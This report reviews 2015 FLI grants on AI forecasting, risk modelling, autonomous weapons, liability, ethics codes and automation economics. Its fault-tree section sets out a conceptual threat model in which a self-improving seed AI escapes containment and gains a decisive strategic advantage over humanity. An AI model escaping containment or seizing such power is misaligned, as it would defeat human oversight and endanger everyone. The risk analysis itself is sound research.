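The other line of work was a collection of cases in which a technology improved abruptly. For example, if the best machine of some kind had gained 5 units of performance a year for decades, a new design that added 100 units at once would be twenty years of progress in one step. Such a collection shows that jumps happen, but to learn how often, a researcher also has to count the technologies that improved steadily.

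### The 2016 survey of researchers

AI Impacts became widely known for a survey that the proposal didn't mention. In May and June 2016, Grace and four co-authors asked machine learning researchers when they expected AI to outperform people. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) thank FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy for supporting the work, but they don't specify which FLI grant helped pay for it. Grace's award is the most likely source, but Owain Evans, another author, also had a 2015 grant, and three of the five authors belonged to FHI, which shared the center grant.

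They invited everyone who published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

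The respondents, mainstream researchers surveyed a year after FLI began funding AI safety work, gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI, with human extinction as the example. The team also showed them part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it described a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% considered work on that problem less valuable at that moment than work on other problems in the field.

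The answers depended heavily on the wording. The team asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so this date should be no later than the date for HLMI. Respondents put it 122 years away, 77 years later than HLMI. The answers also depended on whether the team asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached or for the probability by a given year. In the team's regression, people who were asked for years gave dates about 29% sooner. The team knew of no evidence that either form is more accurate, so it averaged them.

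Critics of expert forecasts can cite a long study of political predictions, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues raised this themselves and offered three replies:

- Single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular.
- Performance in several areas of AI, among them computer vision and game playing, has shown the same regularity, and experts can use it.
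- The average of many people's predictions is usually much better than one person's.

The third reply is weaker than it looks, because averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. The more specific forecasts the team collected are a partial test. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could. They expected AI to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by about 2026, but teachers were dealing with essays written by ChatGPT by 2023.

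People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer, so the team kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. It then compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, though the non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). These differences probably had little effect on the results, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast. Forecasts did vary by region, with researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expecting it in 74.

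According to Grace's 2025 AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey method, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Co-author Allan Dafoe drew on the paper in his 2018 proposal to FLI.

### The surveys since

Horowitz and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a survey in late 2019, which included some of the 2016 respondents, had produced nearly the same date, 2060. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same, so the answers can be compared over time. Korzekwa and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The figures for that round here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site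 Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, then moved about 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. A policymaker relying on the survey for early warning would have had no more notice than everyone else. The gap between the two wordings has narrowed but is still 56 years, and the survey team says it is unclear why it is so large.

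In the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%, half the 2016 rate. The team also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues it used to find researchers. The direction of the resulting error is uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a different selection problem, that AI researchers as a group may be unusually optimistic about their field. It also lists sensitivity to question wording as a well-documented weakness of such surveys.

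Grace replied to critics in 2025 that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method, partly because AI Impacts had described the 2022 survey too briefly. That answers some complaints about sampling but doesn't resolve the wording problem, since even a perfect sample would still give two dates half a century apart.

The most quoted number from the latest round is the median 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18%. Quotations often mention only extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, described the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Respondents were also counting futures in which people survive but never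 regain control, and the survey can't show how much of the 10% they assigned to each outcome.

Researchers who see a serious risk disagree on a remedy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed. But support for more safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 72%.

### A fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

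Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed using fault trees to break the outcome into steps and study each one, whereas surveys collect opinions about the outcome as a whole. Engineers use fault trees to assess the safety of nuclear power stations and other complex systems.

A fault tree starts with the accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. For example, a cellar floods if there is heavy rain AND the pump doesn't run, and the pump doesn't run if it is broken OR the power is off. An AND gate requires every cause below it to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur.

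Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett built such a tree for artificial superintelligence (ASI), with part of the money coming from FLI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, begin with a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself. It goes through a "takeoff", a series of ever more intelligent versions, until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. The top event happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

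1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible at all.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails. Containment means any measure that stops the AI from gaining the decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Each condition can have its own branches. People could create a seed AI by designing something new OR by emulating a whole human brain. Emulation requires scanning a brain AND translating the scan into a digital model AND running the model. Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions to particular branches. For example, review boards for risky research could influence which kinds of seed AI get built. The technique comes from influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to show how a choice affects events.

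They assign no probabilities, so the numbers below are invented to show how the branch for failed containment would work.

- Limits on the takeoff fail if they fail against a fast takeoff (say 20%) OR a slow one (50%). That gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
- Containment of the finished superintelligence fails if its makers never attempt any (25%) OR it escapes (60%). That gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.7.
- The whole branch fails if both things happen, and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

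If review boards cut the chance that developers skip containment from 25% to 5%, the result for the branch would fall only from 42% to 37%, because most of the danger comes from escape. Halving the chance of escape to 30% instead would lower the result to 29%. With trustworthy numbers, a funder could use this calculation to choose between the two measures.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of gates. Barrett and Baum write at one point that containment fails if either the takeoff limits or the containment of the superintelligence fails, but then restate this as requiring both a takeoff and a failure to contain the result. The second version fits their definition better, since a superintelligence that stays contained has gained no advantage. An OR gate would raise the 42% to 88%. The causes are also unlikely to be independent. An AI that improves too fast for anyone to intervene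 is probably also harder to confine, in which case multiplying the separate probabilities would understate the risk.

Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction during the takeoff. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether developers need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure had a 50% chance of failing, the attempt would fail 6% of the time if one measure were enough and 94% of the time if all four were needed.

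Besides the diagram, Baum had promised FLI estimates of how likely the steps were and when they might happen, and calculations of how much each action would help. In the paper, he and Barrett leave this to later work because many of the quantities are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would take a lot of research. They answer the objection that superintelligence is too novel for established methods by pointing out that it still involves people, technologies and chains of events, as other accidents do. They argue that uncertain parameters mean "quantification should proceed carefully, not that it should not proceed". Until the estimates are made, the tree can help people communicate and show them which early events to watch for.

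That is a fair defence of the diagram, which does make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who argue about the overall risk can find out that they differ only on whether an AI would escape. But it doesn't justify any estimate of the overall risk, because nobody has records of seed AIs like the failure records nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the subject, still found it difficult to use analyses of catastrophic AI risk directly for choosing safeguards or setting risk thresholds.

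The tree also can't be combined with the survey's 10%, because the survey's question counted a permanent and severe loss of control along with extinction. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of its future would not in itself be a catastrophe for humanity.

### Early or late safety work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, asked how people worried about AI should divide their effort. They should work directly on making human-level AI safe if it is twenty years away, but may do more good by persuading others to enter the field if it is fifty years away.

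Cotton-Barratt's published model probably did not come out of the FLI grant. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) mentions no FLI funding, and in the post announcing it, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he described it as part of the Global Priorities Project. It was FHI's second technical report of 2015, while most FLI projects were due to start around September. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a model with the same main ingredients and says that estimating its parameters would be a major part of the work. The grant seems to have been meant to build on the report.

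Cotton-Barratt compares a "soon" case, in which people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with a "later" case, in which this happens in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone in 2015 thought the later case more likely. He argues that the soon case may still deserve more work, because only people working now can help with it, whereas other people will have decades to work on the later case.

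His reasoning rests on diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem will take ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. One extra year of work therefore matters a great deal if the total is ten years and hardly at all if it is ten thousand. In the model, its value is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that the problem will receive before the deadline. The value of extra work on S relative to L is then

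*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of the case and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. People see nearby problems more clearly, so *n* tends to favour the soon case. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI for estimates and used the medians, which were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon case is about three times as valuable, although that case is less than a quarter as likely.

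This assumes that work done today attracts no further work. A second model, at the opposite extreme, assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With the same diminishing returns, a 1% increase is equally valuable whenever the deadline comes, and it takes less work where less has been done so far. The ratio becomes *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S), where *h* is the work already done. With medians of 0.22 and 3, the result is 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable.

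He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that early scenarios probably deserved more attention than they got. He also suspected they were neglected because someone who spends twenty years preparing for early AI will look foolish if it doesn't arrive, even if the preparation was a sensible bet.

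The models' main weakness is their inputs. Eight people at one institute estimated the first ratio and five estimated each of the others, mostly without discussion. Their estimates of *r*(L)/*r*(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt admitted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and said he would hesitate to take the output at face value. But he argued that because hardly anyone had tried to estimate these quantities, a modest effort might improve the estimates considerably.

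The AI Impacts surveys now offer one such improvement. The 2024 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 18 years, which puts more than half of the probability in the soon case. The first ratio is then above 1, and if the other medians stay the same, the two models give at least 15 and 3, both favouring the soon case. But those other medians are from 2015, before much of today's safety work existed. Using the survey's date for automating all occupations would also give a lower ratio.

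Later papers have extended and questioned the model. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* replaces the choice between two cases with a schedule, in which a single funder decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on gaining influence. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* makes a more basic objection, that preventing an AI takeover does more good if AI arrives late than if it arrives soon. With a late arrival, institutions have more time to adapt, so a world that avoids a takeover is likely to handle its other problems better too. To account for this, Cotton-Barratt's ratio would need another factor, smaller than 1, that neither of his models contains.

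## Weapons, liability and ethics codes: four 2015 grants on rules for AI

Heather Roff, Peter Asaro, Michael Wooldridge and Wendell Wallach won grants in the same round as the forecasters, who had almost nothing to measure. These four had more to start from, because armies already owned missiles that steer themselves and courts had long experience of deciding who pays for an accident. They asked which existing rules would still work once machines act without a person watching, and what should replace the rest.

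### What counts as human control of a weapon

Roff, who studied war and ethics at Arizona State University and Oxford, received $136,918. The United Nations had recently begun discussing autonomous weapons, and many governments and organisations held that such weapons are acceptable only under "meaningful human control", but nobody had settled what the phrase required. According to *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), Roff promised a framework that would define it and a free dataset of semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, would take the results directly to diplomats.

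Roff delivered all of this by the end of 2016. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) lists two papers for UN delegates, a published database and two workshops in Arizona, one of which was part of the joint project.

The idea of meaningful human control was older than the grant. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points to a 2010 statement in which experts meeting in Berlin warned of losing human control over lethal force. Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. He wanted people to control each individual attack, which required them to have enough information about the context, take a positive action and be accountable for the result. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalled that Moyes privately called the phrase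 a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate.

The grant paid for the attempt to give the phrase a definite meaning. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, wrote for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and similar arms. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, isn't controlling anything in a substantive sense. They then set out four conditions for control:

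- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. When it breaks it should fail gently, and its operators should be able to find out which goals it was pursuing and why it acted.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the weapon while that information is still current, and timely intervention remains possible. If the weapon is too fast for people, another system may do the intervening.
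- Somebody answers for the result. This is mainly the person whose action set the process going, but also the organisations that produced the weapon.

The conditions apply before, during and after a war, so they cover design and training as well as combat. Roff and Moyes are strictest about combat. They argue that control has to exist at the level of the single "attack", a term from the law of war, for these reasons:

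1. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians.
2. The law addresses human beings, so a human being has to make this judgement, and has to make it for each attack.
3. Nobody can make it without knowing where and when the weapon will strike.
4. A general who approved the whole campaign therefore does not satisfy the requirement. The judgement belongs to a commander at the tactical level, and a weapon may not move on from one attack to the next until a person orders it to.

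A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in one valley for the next twenty minutes can check the valley for villages and hospitals. If she instead releases it over a whole province for two days, to hit anything that looks like a tank on radar, she can't know whether a tank it finds on the second afternoon is parked beside a school.

The law doesn't say how big an attack can be. One attack may include many strikes on many objects, and no rule fixes how far apart they can be or how long the attack can last. An army could call the two-day sweep a single attack and claim to have complied. This is why Roff and Moyes think a promise to obey existing law isn't enough. They want states to adopt a separate requirement of human control, which would keep armies from stretching the word "attack". But their requirement applies to each attack, so it depends on the definition it is supposed to protect.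 They also leave it to political negotiation to decide how much predictability or information is enough.

They rely on the existing doctrine of command responsibility for accountability. A commander who negligently fails to prevent her subordinates' crimes is responsible only if she had effective control over them. If lawyers treat an autonomous weapon as a tool, she is responsible for using it, as she would be for artillery. If they begin to treat it as an agent, responsibility becomes less clear because it depends on who controlled the agent. Roff compared autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies train to locate mines, whose handlers may be guilty of dereliction of duty if they train or care for the animals badly.

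### 284 weapons

Diplomats at the CCW had been arguing about autonomy using only two or three deployed examples, such as Israel's Harpy, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for more data. Roff searched public sources and compiled a database of 284 systems. She told Kumar that she had covered the major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany.

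She coded each weapon on about 20 variables, including navigation, homing, target identification and firing, recording only whether it had each capability. She then combined the variables into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). The homing missile, which dates from the 1960s, shows why this was useful. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* notes that a person points the missile and decides to launch it, but the missile does some of the work that people imagine only future robots doing.

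Roff found that most "smart" weapons have a lot of self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any have self-determination. In newer systems, she saw less change in hardware than in communications and target identification. She also saw a tendency to give weapons more, and vaguer, tasks.

Diplomats could use this to argue about real systems. But a yes-or-no variable doesn't distinguish a crude targeting function from an excellent one. The coding also records only what a weapon can do, and an army may still require an officer to approve every shot from a weapon that could fire on its own. Roff had promised to show where autonomous functions exist and how people keep them under control, and data on capabilities mainly covers the first.

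A smaller concern is whether the study covered the Harpy, since its Israeli maker falls outside the five countries Roff named. But Article 36 illustrated its account of the study with Brimstone, a missile from Britain, which is also outside the five, so Roff probably didn't apply the limit strictly.

### Where the idea stands at the United Nations

In December 2016 Roff gave the CCW another paper, on whether meaningful human control differs from the American formula, "appropriate human judgment". She later said the two amount to the same thing, because American military law also places the duties on people, not weapons. According to Article 36's summary, the paper proposed that systems able to learn would be unacceptable, since commanders could hardly know what such a system was likely to do. Article 36 presented the paper as a continuation of the FLI project, but Roff acknowledged support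 from Canada's defence department, so FLI deserves only part of the credit.

States took another seven years to begin drafting. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to write "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and presented successive drafts from 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on the elements before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

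Campaigners wanted the conference to turn this text into law quickly. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short schedule, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

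The members settled for a compromise: the experts will spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

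The phrase "meaningful human control" has become popular. The ICRC used it in the title of the appeal it issued during the conference (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026), and Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The phrase has been less useful as a definition. Roff wrote in 2024 that she had "not seen much clarity" come out of a decade of work on it.

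She blames the reading of "control" as physical control. Nobody has ever controlled an arrow after releasing it, and a rule that requires only that a person press the button would favour an unguided bomb over a more accurate weapon that might kill fewer bystanders. She sees control as the rules and procedures that people set up for using a weapon. This is consistent with the 2016 paper, which also extended control to design and accountability. But she has relaxed the requirement that constrained armies most, which gives diplomats some reason to find the concept slippery. In 2016 she and Moyes insisted on a human judgement for every attack, whereas in 2024 she wrote that in a legal review of a weapon the level of the individual attack "does not necessarily matter" if soldiers can use the weapon lawfully.

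Little of the content was new. The duty to take precautions comes from a 1977 treaty, the phrase from Moyes, and the idea that designers should build values into technology from scholars of "responsible innovation". Roff and Moyes combined these in a form that delegates could use. The dataset was more original, and Roff describes it as the first on automation in weapons.

### When nobody is liable

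Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, studied who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. In his proposal, which the Future of Life Institute published, he promised "a book-length publication" with a theory and recommendations for policymakers.

In a short conference paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) traces the problem to two features that occur together. These agents may behave in ways their makers couldn't have predicted, and they act in the world without being legal persons.

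An invented case shows why the combination matters. A family buys a shopping assistant that continues to learn after the sale. They ask it for a cheap phone charger. Over the months it has learned from data on thousands of offers that the lowest prices come from certain anonymous sellers, and it buys a counterfeit charger that sets fire to the neighbour's flat. The seller has vanished. The neighbour can try three other targets:

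- The maker of the assistant. Negligence means failing to guard against a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. In product liability, as Asaro describes it, the maker has to ensure that the product works as designed and has to foresee likely problems. Courts ask whether the maker knew of the danger, whether a reasonable person would have known, or whether normal industry practice would have revealed it. This assistant worked as designed on the day of sale and learned the habit later, from data that the maker never saw.
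- The family. Someone who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable because they chose to misuse it. The family misused nothing. They asked for a charger.
- The assistant. It made the choice, but it can't own money, appear in court or suffer a punishment.

If the shopper were human, the neighbour would have someone to sue. An employer is liable for damage that an employee causes while doing the job, such as when a delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual route. If the driver had taken the truck to visit a friend, the driver would be liable instead. The law deals with unpredictable employees by making them liable when they act outside the job. When an AI assistant acts outside its job, nobody is liable, and the neighbour bears the loss.

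A lawyer for the neighbour might answer that even if nobody could foresee this fire, the maker could foresee some kind of trouble from a product that never stops learning, so releasing it without limits would be negligent. Asaro partly agrees. He writes that unpredictability alone isn't an insurmountable problem, because the law could hold the people who introduce it liable. He sees more difficulty in doing this without discouraging useful products, and he finds fault with each available method.

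Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any of the parties at fault, usually the richest. This compensates victims well if a large company is involved. But large companies would respond by preventing customers from modifying their products, and the hobbyists and open-source programmers who contribute much of the innovation couldn't pay for the damage their products might do.

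Strict liability makes a designated party pay regardless of fault. The keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for any harm it does because tigers are known to be dangerous, while ordinary rules apply to domestic animals. Some roboticists had suggested classifying robots the same way. Asaro objects that a system that rewrites itself, unlike a dog, may become dangerous, and its owner may not know that it has changed. He argues that firms facing such a large and uncertain risk would avoid the technology or go bankrupt. He expects strict liability to work best where profits are high, as in financial trading, self-driving cars or medical robots.

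Pooled insurance would spread the cost, but an insurer has to estimate the risk before it can set a premium, and these systems are too unpredictable for that. Governments could also ban autonomous agents and lose their benefits, or permit them and leave some victims uncompensated, which Asaro thinks would provoke a backlash against the technology.

Asaro would prefer to rethink the concepts of agency, causation and responsibility themselves, but he admits that it is "not yet clear how this might work" and calls his statement of the problem a first step. His criticisms of the existing methods are good, but he compares those methods with an ideal. A legislature has to choose among imperfect rules, and he doesn't rank them.

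By January 2017 Asaro had extended the analysis to armed robots. War crimes require intent, but a weapon's code is as impersonal as the code that freezes a computer screen, according to a Future of Life Institute article on his work. In slides for a talk, Asaro (2017) listed the weapon itself, the state and, in practice, "nobody" among the candidates for blame. On policing, he concluded that robots should not use force autonomously. Police may kill only to prevent an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and a robot would need a physical model of the scene and a psychological model of the suspect's intentions to recognise such a threat. Officers also shoot mostly in self-defence, which doesn't apply to a robot, and a robot could often disrupt the threat without killing anyone.

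In the same slides, Asaro still listed regulating manufacturers through law, ethics boards and engineer training as future work. The promised book does not seem to have appeared. FLI received a clear diagnosis and some applications of it, but not the general policy recommendations.

Asaro was adding to an established debate. The philosophers Andreas Matthias, in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", had already argued that autonomous machines might leave nobody responsible for a death (*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, The Gradient). Lawyers had responded by drawing on product liability, agency law and the law of war (Chinen 2016, *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*). Asaro had written about punishing robots in 2011. The grant let him connect the philosophers' concern to the lawyers' remedies and explain why those remedies only partly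 resolve it.

### A code of ethics for AI research

Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed to begin developing a code of ethics for AI with two philosophers at the university, Paula Boddington and Peter Millican. His model was medicine, where researchers expect to consider a code of ethics whenever they plan a study. The main result was Boddington's book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in 2017. The three also edited a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on ethics and AI that year.

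Boddington asks how to write a code of ethics for AI, and whether AI raises ethical questions that other technologies don't. She draws on scholarship on professional ethics. Patients can't check a doctor's decisions, so they depend on standards that the profession sets and enforces, and a doctor who breaks them may lose the right to practise. AI researchers have no comparable profession. They come from several disciplines, many work for companies that set their goals, and no body licenses them or can expel them.

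Such codes also assume that professionals control what they do and can therefore answer for it, which is less certain with AI. If a system's makers can't fully predict or explain its behaviour, a rule requiring them to prevent harm may demand more than they can do. Asaro's problem arises here too, but at an earlier stage. Courts decide who should pay after harm occurs, whereas a code has to set out in advance an engineer's duties to people her system may affect in ways she can't foresee.

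The project laid groundwork, much as its title promised, but did not produce a code that a laboratory could adopt. In January 2017 FLI took a quicker route at a conference in Asilomar, California, where researchers endorsed 23 short principles on safety, values and long-term risks. Those principles reached a far larger audience than Boddington's book, but no one had the power to enforce them, a weakness that her comparison with medicine brings out.

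### The Hastings Center workshops

Wallach, a Yale ethicist who had co-written *Moral Machines*, a 2008 book on teaching robots right from wrong, knew that many separate groups were working on parts of the subject. In the proposal, which Bostrom (2015) reprinted in *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants*, the applicants say that engineers, lawyers and ethicists were often unaware of one another's work, so they missed gaps and repeated what others had done. The grant would pay the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, to hold three workshops for experts from the various fields. The project would produce a research and policy agenda for a special report in the *Hastings Center Report*, a shorter version for a science or engineering journal, and two public symposia, one of them webcast.

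The Hastings Center published the project's final recommendations in 2018. The main one was that companies, governments, international bodies and research laboratories should convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI. The congress would start work on a permanent international mechanism to monitor AI development and look for gaps in its oversight.

The mechanism came from an earlier proposal by Wallach and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who in 2015 suggested "governance coordinating committees" for new technologies in general. They argued that legislation moves too slowly to keep up with a fast-changing technology, and that much of the governing happens through industry standards, codes of conduct and professional guidelines. Many organisations write these rules, and none has an overview of them all. A coordinating committee would look for gaps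 and press suitable organisations to fill them, but would not regulate anything itself. It might notice, for example, that three standards bodies were writing safety rules for delivery robots while nobody was dealing with the video the robots record.

Such a committee costs little and doesn't need a vote in parliament, but without legislation behind it, it has no power over a company that ignores it. It therefore suits a field whose members want to cooperate but don't know what the others are doing, and does little to stop a developer who cuts corners to get ahead of its rivals.

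Wallach and Marchant adapted the idea to AI in a 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. The organisers planned the congress for Prague in April 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic. In 2023, at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, Wallach and Anja Kaspersen proposed a framework for governing AI internationally. It included a neutral technical body to track which standards were widely accepted, and a global observatory for AI. Of the four projects, Wallach's is the most clearly linked to later proposals for international institutions. But he and Marchant had published the central idea before the FLI grant, so the workshops can be credited with applying it to AI and gathering support for it, not with originating it.

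## Economics: an automated economy, the future of work and trading algorithms

In its 2015 call, FLI also asked what automation would do to jobs and incomes. Michael Webb, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, won $76,318 to study how a country should tax and subsidise its people as machines take over their work. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, won $69,000 to bring the subject to Washington. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, won $200,000 to study financial markets, where algorithms already did much of the trading.

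### Taxing an economy that needs fewer workers

Webb's proposal, which Kumar (2016) reprinted in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, describes a conflict that gets worse as automation spreads:

1. Technological progress depends on human effort. Somebody has to invent the machines and start the firms that use them.
2. People generally make less effort if the government takes more of what they earn by it.
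3. Automation may leave less skilled people with lower pay or no work, so the government may have to redistribute more to support them.
4. The money comes from the people who still work. Their taxes rise as their number falls, which discourages the effort that further progress needs.

In an invented economy of 100 people, each worker produces 100 units a year and the government pays 40 to everyone without work. If ten people have no work, the other 90 must raise 400 units, which takes a tax of 4.4%. If each worker also produces 5 units less for every ten percentage points of tax, the government has to set a higher rate to make up for the lost output, which lowers output again.

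| People without work | Tax rate if effort stays the same | Tax rate if effort falls | Output per worker if effort falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 98 |
| 30 | 17% | 19% | 91 |
| 50 | 40% | 55% | 72 |
| 55 | 49% | 85% | 57 |
| 60 | 60% | no rate raises enough | – |

The response to taxes hardly matters while most people work, but it makes the system collapse once somewhere between 55 and 60 people are out of work.

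Automation should also make the remaining workers more productive. If each could produce 200 units before tax, and responded to taxes in the same proportion, a tax rate of 37% would support 60 people without work. But if voters wanted the payments to keep up with wages, rising from 40 units to 80, the system would fail at the same point as before. The outcome therefore depends on whether productivity grows faster than the cost of redistribution, and taxes affect productivity growth.

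This is why Webb wanted to find the best *path* of taxes and subsidies over the whole transition. Suppose low taxes now would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year. After 25 years the economy would be 28% larger than it would otherwise have been and could support more people, but those who lost their jobs in the early years would have had less help. A subsidy for research might raise growth without cutting payments as much. Webb thought some paths might avoid the conflict altogether.

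The first premise is the weakest. If machines eventually do the research as well, progress will no longer depend on the effort of taxed workers, and the government could tax the machines' owners instead. That tax would still discourage people from investing in machines, but the harm would come from different taxes than before, so Webb's version fits the transition better than the fully automated economy that follows.

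Kumar lists only two results, both courses taught at the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition, the programme for gifted schoolchildren that FLI also funded in 2015. The list dates from October 2016, about a year into the grant, when a doctoral student could hardly have finished a theory of this size. *In Conversation With Michael Webb*, a later description of his research by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also omits the planned theory. It covers only his recent projects, so he may have worked on the theory without publishing it.

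The institute mentions a study that found researchers are becoming less productive. This bears on Webb's first premise, because if each researcher finds fewer new ideas, growth requires more and more research effort, and a tax that discourages effort does more harm. The other project concerned the effects of automation on the labour market. Webb became known for measuring how exposed each occupation is to AI by comparing the texts of patents with descriptions of the tasks people do at work. A government could use such a measure to identify whose work is at risk, but not to decide how to design a tax. The measure's only apparent connection to the grant is its author and general subject.

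### A summit in Washington

Vardi proposed a one-day meeting on AI and work, to be sponsored by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments and laboratories. He chose Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come, according to the proposal in Kumar's *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (2016).

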